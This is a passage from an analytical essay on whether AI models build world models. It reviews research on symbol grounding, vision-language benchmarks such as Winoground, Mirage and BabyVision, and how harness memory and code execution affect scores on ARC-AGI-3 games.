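If the problem is a lack of perception, training on images should help most with words for things people can see. In *Grounded Concreteness*, Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026) compared two Llama 3.1 text models with the Llama 3.2 vision models built on them, using text-only questions. They scored each question by the average concreteness of its words, using human ratings in which "apple" is more concrete than "justice". The smaller vision model answered 77.5% of questions correctly, against 68.0% for its text counterpart, and the larger one answered 85.5%, against 78.8%. The vision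 models' lead was widest on the most concrete questions.

The result fits the prediction, but image training may not be the cause. Roy and colleagues note that they tested only one family of models and could not control for word frequency. More seriously, Meta said on releasing the vision models that it had added image input without changing the language model's parameters. If so, the two models in each pair should answer text-only questions almost identically, and the lead may come from another difference, such as the prompt format or the versions compared. A better control would be to continue training two copies of one model, one on text with images and the other on an equal amount of extra text.

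### How a word becomes linked to a scene

In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) traced how links between words and the things they refer to form during training. They used transcripts of children and parents talking, with notes on what was happening around them. Each word had two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech. The researchers gave the model no explicit link between the "book" a child takes from its mother and the "book" the child talks about.

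Wu and colleagues measured the link by how much lower the spoken word's surprisal, −log P(word | context), was when the scene contained the matching object than when it contained a different one. In transformers this difference grew steadily during training. At first it was larger for words whose two tokens often occurred together, but that relationship later weakened while the difference kept growing, so simple co-occurrence doesn't fully explain the link.

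Much of the computation took place in a few middle-layer attention heads (parts of a layer that each compute their own attention weights), which carried information from the object in the scene to the position just before the spoken word. In a 12-layer model, switching off about seven of these heads raised the average surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62, roughly halving the typical probability of the right word. Switching off the same number of random heads made no difference.

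Mamba-2, a non-transformer network that processes text through a running internal state, also formed the links, but the LSTM, an older design, did not. Wu and colleagues attribute the LSTM's failure to its inability to look up an earlier item by its content. Architecture therefore affects whether the links form, but ordinary transformers already have what the task requires.

In the main experiment the scene consisted of text tokens, so the model was linking one set of symbols to another. Wu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with photographs, using an image encoder trained without text to turn them into vectors. The effect was somewhat smaller, but switching off the relevant heads again did more damage than switching off random ones. They also found similar heads in the full-sized LLaVA, but did not test the effect of switching them off.

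### Good predictions from a poor model of the world

A model can also predict well while its behaviour suggests a confused picture of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), researchers trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan, each written as a start, a destination and a series of turns. The models gave good directions, but the map reconstructed from their routes contained streets with physically impossible orientations, even though the researchers added a non-existent street only when no real one could explain a turn. Correct routes with a few random errors added did not produce such a map.

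*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) objects that routes alone can't show whether a model has a bad internal map or navigates badly with a good one. Experiments that edited the model's internal states found that it contains a faithful map and uses it to navigate. The faults would then lie in how the model tracks its position and chooses routes. A passenger would get lost either way, but more training might fix poor navigation without changing the map.

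In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can apply what it has learned to a new task. They trained a transformer on the positions of simulated planets, and it predicted orbits accurately even in solar systems it had never seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to output the gravitational force on a planet. Its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravitation, in which force is proportional to the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The formula that best fit its answers made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

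The test is harder than it looks. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but that mass barely affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, so representing it would have done little to help the model predict positions. Kepler also predicted orbits accurately without a law of force. Still, a model that had learned mechanics should have produced one law rather than several.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello. They trained models further on small, arbitrary tasks that depended only on the state of the board. The models tended to group positions by which moves were legal next. By contrast, a model that organises its knowledge by board should give the same answer to two move sequences that lead to the same position, and usually different answers for different positions. The result is compatible with the editing experiment by Li and colleagues, because a model can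 use its internal board to find legal moves and still rely on those moves when it learns a new task.

### Testing the picture on new tasks

Next-token training rewards an internal map only as far as it improves the next prediction, so training on a single task does little to make the map useful for anything else. The New York and orbit models were each trained on a single task, and their failures are therefore weak evidence about models trained on text that covers thousands of tasks. Researchers can read the locations of cities and the dates of people's deaths from Llama 2, but encyclopedias state these facts, so this result doesn't show that text conveys what people seldom write down.

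Researchers could close both gaps with a simulated town in which they know the position, weight and movement of every object. They would generate ordinary descriptions of the town, leaving out what people normally leave out. They would train models of several sizes on the descriptions alone, on descriptions with pictures, or on descriptions with records of what happened after each action, keeping the total amount of data the same. They would probe each model for the town's layout and edit the model's internal states to see whether it uses them. They would then ask the models about situations absent from the training data, such as the best route after a bridge closes or what happens when someone pulls out the bottom box of a stack.

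If the text-only models caught up on these questions as they grew, that would support the scaling view. If they fell short at every size while the models trained with pictures or actions succeeded, that would support LeCun's claim that a world model has to come from perception. If probes found an accurate map of the town in all the models but the models still failed the new questions, they would lack the ability to use the map, which more pictures would not supply.

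## Whether vision-language models use what is in the image

If a world model has to come from perception, as LeCun argues, pictures should tie a model's words to things better than text alone can, but only when the model uses them. A vision-language model can make little use of its pictures because training corrects it only through the text it produces. When the question alone makes the right answer likely, ignoring the picture adds little to the training loss. Researchers can check for this by changing or removing the picture and seeing whether the answer changes.

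### Word order and overlapping circles

Winoground, which Thrush and colleagues released in 2022, contains 400 sets of two pictures and two captions. The captions in a set use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". Both pictures show plants and a lightbulb, so a model can't match them to their captions just by recognising the objects. The model scores how well each caption fits each picture, and on the strictest measure it gets a set right only if both correct pairings score higher than both wrong ones. People got about 86% of the sets right, while every model in the original study scored below the one in six expected from guessing.

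In *Vision language models are blind* (2024), Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues tested models on drawings with almost nothing to recognise. For example, the models had to decide whether two circles overlap or count how often two lines cross. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude averaged under 60% accuracy. They did much better when the shapes were further apart.

The best models now rarely fail elementary questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 text and image questions that are easy for people. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% under a stricter rule that required consistent success over repeated attempts and closely related versions of a question. Visual perception was involved in 73% of all wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped far less with these errors than with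 errors involving text and symbols. The questions overrepresent known weaknesses, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong.

### Describing pictures that nobody supplied

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, such as what type of fracture is visible in an X-ray, and gave them to models without any images. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average, instead of pointing out that the image was missing. When the prompts included extra instructions that testers commonly add to image questions, most models described missing images 90% to 100% of the time. Asadi and colleagues call such a description a mirage.

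The invented details included car number plates and expiry dates. Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying the images. Across all five kinds, it named diseases much more often than it called the image normal or gave no diagnosis, and its frequent diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose photograph fails to upload could therefore receive an alarming diagnosis that isn't based on any image.

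Next, they gave four models the questions from six widely used image and video tests, again without the pictures. They define a model's mirage score on a test as

accuracy without images / accuracy with images

The models' scores averaged 70% to 80%. The averages for individual tests ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical tests near the top.

This ratio exaggerates how much the models can infer from the text, because it includes lucky guesses. Random guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right, so a model that scored 75% on them with images would have a mirage score of 67% even if it only guessed without them. On MMMU-Pro, a test of university subjects with four options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with images and 47.9% without, for a mirage score of 63%. Guessing would give 25%, so images account for 28 of the 51 points that GPT-5.1 scored above chance, and the text for the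 other 23.

Even so, scoring 23 points above chance without a picture is a lot, especially as MMMU-Pro was meant to exclude questions that models could answer from the text. Some of the questions and answers may have leaked into the training data. Merely mentioning the name of a test improved the models' accuracy, which suggests they had learned patterns specific to it.

Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 usually did worse on questions with missing pictures when the prompt acknowledged that there was no picture and told it to guess. On MMMU-Pro, its results were worse with this prompt in 23 of 30 subjects, better in five and equal in two. They suggest that a model that answers as if it had a picture draws on hidden patterns that it does not use when told to guess. They acknowledge that they haven't identified the mechanism, and the instruction to guess may simply have led the model to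 reason less carefully. In either case, test makers who tell a model to guess in order to find questions that don't need the picture will miss some of them.

The researchers also trained a small text-only model on more than 570,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On unseen questions from the same collection, it outperformed all the leading vision-language models they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than ten points on average. In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, Marcus takes this top rank as a sign that "something is deeply wrong". The problem is mainly with the test. The small model was trained on the collection's own question patterns, so its success doesn't show that the leading models also rely on such patterns to answer.

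### What remains after filtering

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean to measure how well models use images. They first run every model on a test without the images and remove each question that any model answered correctly. They then compare the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. The filter removed about three quarters of the questions in each of three tests. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

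| Test and model | All questions, no images | All questions, with images | Remaining questions, with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 67.1 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 68.2 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 41.1 |
| MedXpertQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 39.1 |
| MedXpertQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 52.3 |
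| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 22.1 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 23.2 |

Asadi and colleagues report that in every case they tested, a model's score without images was higher than the gain from adding them, but their own counts for the filter include exceptions. On MedXpertQA, a medical test, Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points with them. Its gain on MicroVQA also exceeded its score without images.

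The filter also removes many sound questions. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), so luck alone could remove nearly half of a flawless test. The remaining questions are those that all three models got wrong without the picture, so they include many whose wording points to a wrong answer. This helps explain why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining questions in MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, when random guessing would give 20%.

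The selection makes high scores more informative, because a model that ignored the pictures would tend to repeat its earlier wrong answers and score close to zero on the remaining questions. All three models scored 67% to 73% on the remaining MMMU-Pro questions, so they must have been using the pictures. Their scores on the remaining MicroVQA questions were low enough that the pictures may have contributed little. How much a model relies on images therefore depends on the subject, and Asadi and colleagues don't claim that models never use them.

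### Two kinds of mirage

When a model answers a question without a picture, the text may have given the answer away, or the model may have built up something like a picture internally and answered from that. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) call these cases textual biases and spurious images. They looked for signs of both in the activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL.

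A single answer isn't enough to tell whether a model used the picture it was given. Ben-Levi and colleagues therefore labelled an answer as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer, in similar words, without the picture. If the model objected that the picture was missing, they labelled its answer with the picture as normal. They reworded each question four times and looked for cases where one wording led to a mirage-like answer and another didn't. This gave them pairs of answers to nearly the same question about the same picture.

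Linear probes on the main activations distinguished the two kinds of answer 57% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and the test, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes on the difference between the activations with and without the picture reached 71% to 97%. These higher figures are less impressive because the researchers assigned the labels using the answers given without the picture, so these probes had access to activations closely tied to the labels.

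The case for two mechanisms rests mainly on how the tests differ. Mirages were easiest to detect on VQA-RAD, a set of short questions about medical scans. To measure how much a question's text helps, Ben-Levi and colleagues compute

log p(right answer | question) − log p(right answer | "What is the answer?")

For Ovis, this averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, but −0.41 on VQA-RAD. The text of the VQA-RAD questions made the right answer less likely, yet the model still produced mirages. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that its mirages on VQA-RAD come mostly from spurious images, while those on the other tests are a mix of both kinds. They present this as a hypothesis because they did not alter the activations to see whether the answers changed.

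If the hypothesis is right, removing questions with revealing text will not stop a model from inventing pictures. Ben-Levi and colleagues also found no trace of mirages in the vision encoders, but this doesn't show that the encoders work well. In a standard design, the encoder processes only the picture, and both answers in a pair concern the same picture, so the encoder's activations are identical for both.

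### Puzzles for small children

When a test requires expert knowledge, a model can often answer from what it knows instead of what is in the image. *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this with 388 picture puzzles based on children's textbooks and tests of visual development. The puzzles fall into 22 types in four groups. The table gives accuracy in per cent for 16 adults and three of the models.

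| Group and examples | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine discrimination: find the odd one out, match a shadow | 92.3 | 46.2 | 27.3 | 14.3 |
| Tracking: follow a tangled line, solve a maze | 94.6 | 43.4 | 34.9 | 13.7 |
| Space: count stacked blocks, fold paper | 94.7 | 53.7 | 35.2 | 12.8 |
| Patterns: continue a rotation, overlay two shapes | 97.8 | 53.9 | 54.9 | 17.0 |
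| All | 94.1 | 49.7 | 34.4 | 14.2 |

The adults counted every stack of blocks correctly, while the best model counted 20.5% correctly. Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the puzzles to 20 children at each of the ages 3, 6, 10 and 12. Most models scored below the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro scored above the three-year-olds but about 20 points below the six-year-olds. These comparisons are rough because they rest on 20 questions and children from a single school.

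Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to a "verbalization bottleneck", meaning that models describe a picture in words before they reason about it. A phrase such as "a red car on a road" preserves most of what matters in many photographs, but words can't easily capture the exact curve of an edge. In one puzzle, three tangled lines lead from pieces of rubbish to coloured bins, and a person would follow each line with their eyes or a finger. Gemini instead described each route in words ("curves down", "runs along the bottom") and switched to the wrong line at a crossing.

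The vectors from the vision encoder stay in the prompt, and the language model can attend to them at every step of its reasoning, so this account isn't literally correct. But the chain of thought consists of words, so the model can't draw a half-traced line in it, which would put the bottleneck in the reasoning.

A training experiment gives this idea some support. Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-VL 8B on 1,400 similar puzzles, rewarding it only for right answers. Its overall score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, with gains in three of the groups, but its tracking score fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. They suggest that the training mainly encouraged longer reasoning in words, which does little to help with following a line.

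Another of their experiments counts against the idea that the main obstacle is putting things into words. They gave 280 of the puzzles to image-generating models, which could draw the solution instead of describing it. The best of these got 18.3% right overall and 6.7% on tracking, and none solved a single maze. The scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because drawing an exact route is a different task from naming where it ends. But if words were the main obstacle, drawing should have helped more.

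Model size made a modest difference. Among the reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL, accuracy was 14.6% with 4 billion parameters, 13.1% with 8 billion, 17.4% with 32 billion and 22.2% with 235 billion. Chen and colleagues conclude that progress may require new architectures or training methods. Accuracy varied far more between companies than between sizes, with Gemini scoring more than three times as high as Claude Opus 4.5.

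### Reading a scene

By autumn 2026 researchers had moved on to harder tests. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) contrasts BabyVision, which covers what a picture explicitly shows, with its own questions about what a scene implies, which are based on 288 images and 234 videos. According to Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), one question is whether two more white books would fit on a library shelf, and another is which way the wind is blowing based on a flag. Models answer in their own words, and an answer counts only if it meets every requirement on a human-written list.

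On a test that Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI, built with Elorian, people passed 93.1% of the time and GPT-6 Astra passed 53.6% of the time. Scale Labs later listed Gemini 4 Argon at 55.4%. Each model's score has a margin of error of about four points, so the two are effectively tied.

*Reasoning Doesn't Start With Language* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Andrew Dai, chief executive of Elorian, argues that simply scaling language-centred designs may not fix complex visual reasoning. Elorian sells visual reasoning models, so it benefits when general-purpose models look weak. The test can't establish Dai's claim by itself, because a model can correctly identify what is in a scene and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

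Elorian published six questions on which GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer in all three attempts. For example, all three models answered that the wind was blowing a flag from right to left, when it was blowing towards the camera. Elorian presumably chose these examples because they are striking. Still, random errors in perception would produce varied answers, so the agreement suggests that the models share assumptions about what such pictures usually show.

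### Reconstructing a flat from photographs

In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a model receives about 20 photographs of the inside of a flat and has to draw the floor plan. It does this for 50 flats and can keep notes from one to the next. Half of the score depends on which rooms connect. It is the number of connections found in both the model's plan and the real flat, divided by the number found in either. A plan with five of six real connections and one invented connection would score 5/7, or 0.71, on this half. The rest depends mostly on how many rooms and doors there are and how the doors are distributed. Andon Labs then rescales the total so that random plans score 0 and perfect ones score 1.

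Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.586, the same as people. The human score comes from only 12 of the flats. It is far from perfect, so the task is hard for people too. The table compares successive models on this test and on Humanity's Sixth Sense.

| Model | Humanity's Sixth Sense (%) | Blueprint-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.0 | 0.336 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 31.2 | 0.369 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.6 | 0.497 |
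| Claude Opus 5 | 30.5 | 0.304 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.6 | 0.512 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 32.6 | 0.336 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41.6 | 0.386 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 55.4 | 0.544 |
| People | 93.1 | 0.586 |

Newer models from each company do better on both tests, but people are far ahead on one and barely ahead on the other. Part of the reason may be that knowing how flats are usually laid out helps with the floor plans. Bathrooms often open onto halls, and a model can record such patterns in its notes. Rescaling the scores against random plans doesn't remove this advantage, because random plans are made without that knowledge. Andon Labs could measure the effect by running the test with photographs of the wrong flats.

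### Scientific images and a simulated robot

The testing firm Artificial Analysis gives models 161 questions about scientific images, along with software for enlarging and measuring the images. A model gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly in all three attempts. The firm's *VIALS-AA* (2026) reports a best score of 64%, by Gemini 4 Carbon, with GPT-6 Astra at 63%. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Astra each answered about three quarters of the questions correctly at least once, but Kimi answered only 45% correctly all three times.

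In one question, the model has to find protein spot 22 in an image of a gel and estimate the protein's weight from the spot's height. Astra enlarged the image once and correctly answered 40–50 kilodaltons (a unit of molecular weight). Grok 4.7 looked at 20 views of the image and answered 50–70. It apparently used the image, but estimated the weight from the height of the printed number "22" and its arrow, which sit slightly higher than the faint spot they label.

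Inspecting an image more often doesn't reliably improve a model's score. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often per question as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored only one percentage point higher (60% versus 59%).

A wrong belief about a scene has more obvious consequences for a robot. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes AA-Robotics-Sim, in which models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model gets five practice rounds and can keep only the notes and code it writes. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

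GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored rounds, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. In every navigation round, every model walked the robot to its goal without disturbing any packages. But across 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

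The successes show that models can connect an instruction to particular objects in an unfamiliar scene, at least in simulation. The failures are weaker evidence about vision, since a model may locate a sock exactly and still be unable to make the robot's fingers pick it up.

### Weighing the explanations

Faulty tests once made models look better at seeing than they were. But faulty tests can't explain models' low scores on tests where people reach 93% or 94%, because people could not score that high unless most of the questions had clear answers.

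Reliance on text and expectations could explain several of the errors in ordinary scenes, including the invented diagnoses, the flag and perhaps the gel. *What's in Common?* (2025) adds evidence from a test in which models name the objects that two pictures share. Models invented shared objects more often when the pictures contained similar objects, which suggests that they relied on which objects tend to appear together in training data. But this explanation doesn't fit the errors on mazes and tangled lines, where neither the question nor general knowledge favours one route over another.

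The vision encoder is a more plausible cause of those failures, though it doesn't explain all of them. If each vector has to summarise a large patch of the picture, two thin lines that cross inside it may be impossible to tell apart. Reasoning couldn't recover the lost detail, which would also explain why longer reasoning helps so little with perception. However, in a later version of their paper on overlapping circles, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained linear probes on the encoders' output and found enough information there to solve the tasks, so in those models the language model was failing to use it. Lack of resolution also can't fully explain the failures on scientific images, since models could enlarge those images to any size.

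The remaining possible explanation is that the training data contain few examples that require a model to compare shapes or follow lines. Models of similar design perform very differently and new versions improve quickly, which supports this explanation, though companies don't disclose what they changed. *What's in Common?* found that larger models did only modestly better, while models trained on several images at once improved more. This supports a broad version of the scaling view, in which the right data matter more than model size. The best evidence for a missing component is that training on similar puzzles didn't improve tracking, but that result comes from one small model and 1,400 examples.

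### Separating the explanations

A better test would use pairs of pictures that differ in a single detail and need different answers to the same question. For example, the red line could lead to the blue bin in one picture and the green bin in the other. A model that did not use the pictures would give the same answer both times, so it could never get both right. Winoground uses a similar idea and needs no filter to remove lucky guesses.

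To test whether a model uses the picture, researchers would run each question with the picture, without it, and with a written description in its place. *VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) provides 209 visual puzzles with human-checked descriptions that don't reveal the rule. A model that solves a puzzle from the description but not from the picture has trouble with perception, while one that fails both has trouble with reasoning. This comparison doesn't work for tangled lines, because an accurate description of where each line goes already contains the answer. For these, researchers would need an open model to probe the vectors from its encoder.

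| Result on a pair of pictures | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| People disagree about the right answers | Faulty test |
| A probe can't tell the two pictures apart from the encoder's vectors | Vision encoder |
| A probe can, but the model gives both pictures the answer it gives without one | Reliance on text |
| A probe can, the model still errs, and training on similar pairs fixes it | Training data |

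If the model still failed after extensive training on such pairs, even though its encoder preserved the difference, the language model might lack a way to work with the picture visually. Researchers could then compare it with a model of the same size, trained on the same data, that can mark up the picture as it reasons. If only the model that marks up the picture learned to follow lines longer than any in its training, Chen and colleagues would be right that the architecture has to change. If both models learned to, more training of the right kind would be enough.

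## What was added to the systems that overcame a failure

A system that succeeds where an earlier one failed usually differs from it in several ways. It may have a larger network, a different architecture, different training or a better harness (the software around the network). To find the cause, researchers have to change one of these and keep the rest the same. Outsiders can seldom do this for size, architecture or training, because the leading companies disclose little about how they build their models. But anyone with access to a model can run it in a different harness, so the cleanest comparisons are between harnesses.

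### One model with different memories

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the non-public ARC-AGI-3 games in two setups. The Standard harness keeps only the model's own notes between moves, while the Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning. The adapter also uses compaction, which replaces an overlong conversation with a summary. The table gives the score and the cost of the whole run at each level of reasoning effort.

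| Reasoning effort | Standard score (%) | Adapter score (%) | Standard cost (thousands of dollars) | Adapter cost (thousands of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26 | 17 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37 | 18 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 41 | 19 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48 | 19 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38 | 21 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 50 | 23 |

Reasoning effort hardly matters with the adapter but matters a great deal without it, presumably because the model then has to work out much of the game again before each move. It is unclear why Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. The adapter added more than 60 points even in the bottom row, where there is little reasoning to preserve if that setting really switches reasoning off. This suggests that preserving hidden reasoning isn't the whole explanation, and much of the gain probably comes from keeping a fuller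 record of the game.

OpenAI had run a similar test on GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. The official harness of the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that retained the reasoning and one that compacted old messages instead of deleting them. With both settings on, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same measure.

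ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. Chollet, quoted by The Decoder, considers general-purpose settings fair if they "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and if testers report the settings and the cost. He acknowledges that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less even.

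The adapter is arguably the fairer test of whether the network lacks something. The human players had no notepad, but they could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. The adapter restores roughly that ability and contains no information about the games.

But memory alone was not enough. With both settings on, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, which ARC Prize designed to be easier than the others, while Astra scored 62.7% on the harder games without the adapter. So something else that OpenAI changed between the two models also mattered, possibly size, training or architecture. The harness also makes a difference for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which according to Faisal scores 49.8% in the Standard harness and 97.5% with an adapter.

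### Requiring a program

A harness can also give a model a place to write and run code. In the most careful comparison of this kind, Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, ran four versions of one agent on the public games. All four used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and could save files and run Python. They differed in what the agent had to produce:

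- The textual version had to keep a written description of the game's rules.
- The executable version also had to maintain a program that simulated the game.
- The simplification version added regular prompts to replace special cases in that program with shared rules.
- The verification version added software that replayed every recorded move in the simulator and compared the predicted screen with the real one, cell by cell.

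| Model and reasoning effort | Textual (%) | Executable (%) | Simplification (%) | Verification (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Better models and more reasoning made the largest difference. The average across the four versions rises from 34% in the top row to 73% in the bottom row, while the best and worst versions in any row are 5 to 14 points apart. Having to maintain an explicit simulator lowered both of GPT-5.5's scores, and Rodionov suspects that it took effort away from playing the game. Verification scored highest every time, but it used about two to three times as many price-weighted tokens as the textual version.

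Small differences in the table mean little, because each agent played each game only once. With GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, the verification version scored 4.8% in the game r11l and the simplification version scored 100%. That one game moved the average by 3.8 points, more than twice the difference between the two versions in the bottom row.

Rodionov later tested GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort. The textual version scored 96.0% and completed every level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline, and the verification version scored 98.8%. On the same 25 games, Sol scored 13.3% in the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. The games were public before Sol's release, so it may have been trained on them, but this applies to all of these scores. Besides Python, Rodionov's harness gives the agent persistent files and prompts it to analyse failed attempts, so it is unknown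 how much of the textual version's 58-point gain over OpenAI's settings comes from Python.

### Symbols that a network writes

Astra's notes in the Standard harness contain the shorthand that attracted Marcus's attention. ARC Prize gives examples from s5i5, a game in which the player lengthens, shortens and turns coloured mechanisms. The entry "rotate=(49,18)" records where to click to turn something, and "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" is part of a plan for the mechanisms with colours 8 and 10. In another game, "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" means that the player is at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west.

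When ARC Prize ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it run code, Astra wrote a new set of tools for each game. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and one to predict the patrols. It used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened, although no rule like Rodionov's verification rule required this. *PRO-LONG* (2026), the paper on the harness, describes a similar case in which an agent wrote a script to replay every logged action and test its model of the game. The harness adds little to a basic coding agent beyond a searchable log of play. If capable models write such checks when they need them, that would help explain why Rodionov gained so little by requiring them.

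Marcus took Astra's symbolic world models as vindication for neurosymbolic AI, and one of his earlier remarks strengthens his case. The hybrid that beat neural models at the Tower of Hanoi was built for that puzzle, but Marcus wanted a general system that "can induce what is needed for the particular occasion". A model that writes a patrol predictor after finding patrols in a maze comes close to that description.

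As far as outsiders know, training alone produced the shorthand and the tools. In the Standard harness, the same network also has to read and apply its notes, and writing symbols down does not guarantee that it will follow rules exactly. Researchers could test how dependably the network uses its notes by changing one coordinate in them and checking whether its next moves change to match. They could also rewrite the notes in ordinary sentences with the same content. If the score stayed the same, the algebraic form would matter less than having a record.

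Python is a different matter, because an interpreter really does apply rules to any value without error, so it does count as a symbolic ingredient of the system. But it was equally available to GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in Rodionov's study, and the large difference between their scores came from the models. Astra also scored 99.9% with the adapter and no place to run code. For these games, then, an interpreter was neither enough for the weaker models nor necessary for the strongest one. (ARC Prize's human testers had no interpreter, so it treats the PRO-LONG results as the joint performance of a model and its tools.)

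### Systems built for the competition

Entrants in the ARC Prize competitions have to run their systems offline on limited hardware, so they have reason to add whatever helps. In 2026, four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, with Yi-Chia Chen in first place. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. Faisal credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and to systems that adapt during the test.

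One highly ranked system that Frieder describes uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit the permitted hardware. For the grid puzzles, several agents separately write programs that turn one grid into another, test them on the examples, and pass their solutions to another agent to revise. For the games, each agent tests guesses about the rules in short bursts of moves and saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. The system is not trained on the test games. It scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard for the grid puzzles. Frieder concludes that no single component accounts for its results on the two tests.

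Some of the winners found that adding components hurt performance. Tufa Labs also won an interim prize in June with a smaller model that played by writing Python. According to ARC Prize, the team attributed its gains to better base models and the use of images as well as text, and found that hand-made tools made the model worse. The third-placed entrant had built software to propose several moves and choose among them, but the best run had all of it switched off. In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), an agent that could run code solved 5 of 20 test grids, while the model answering directly solved 7 in one run and 4 in another. The samples are tiny, but the results show no sign that running code helped.

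The opposite approach is to leave out the neural network, as Case and Danger do with AlexNot in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. AlexNot looks for a short program that reproduces a puzzle's examples, because a short description that fits is more likely to capture the real rule. An evolutionary search repeatedly varies the candidate programs, and hand-written detectors for basic concepts guide the search. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the previous year's winning system scored 24% on the private set at $0.20 per puzzle, more than 5,000 times AlexNot's cost.

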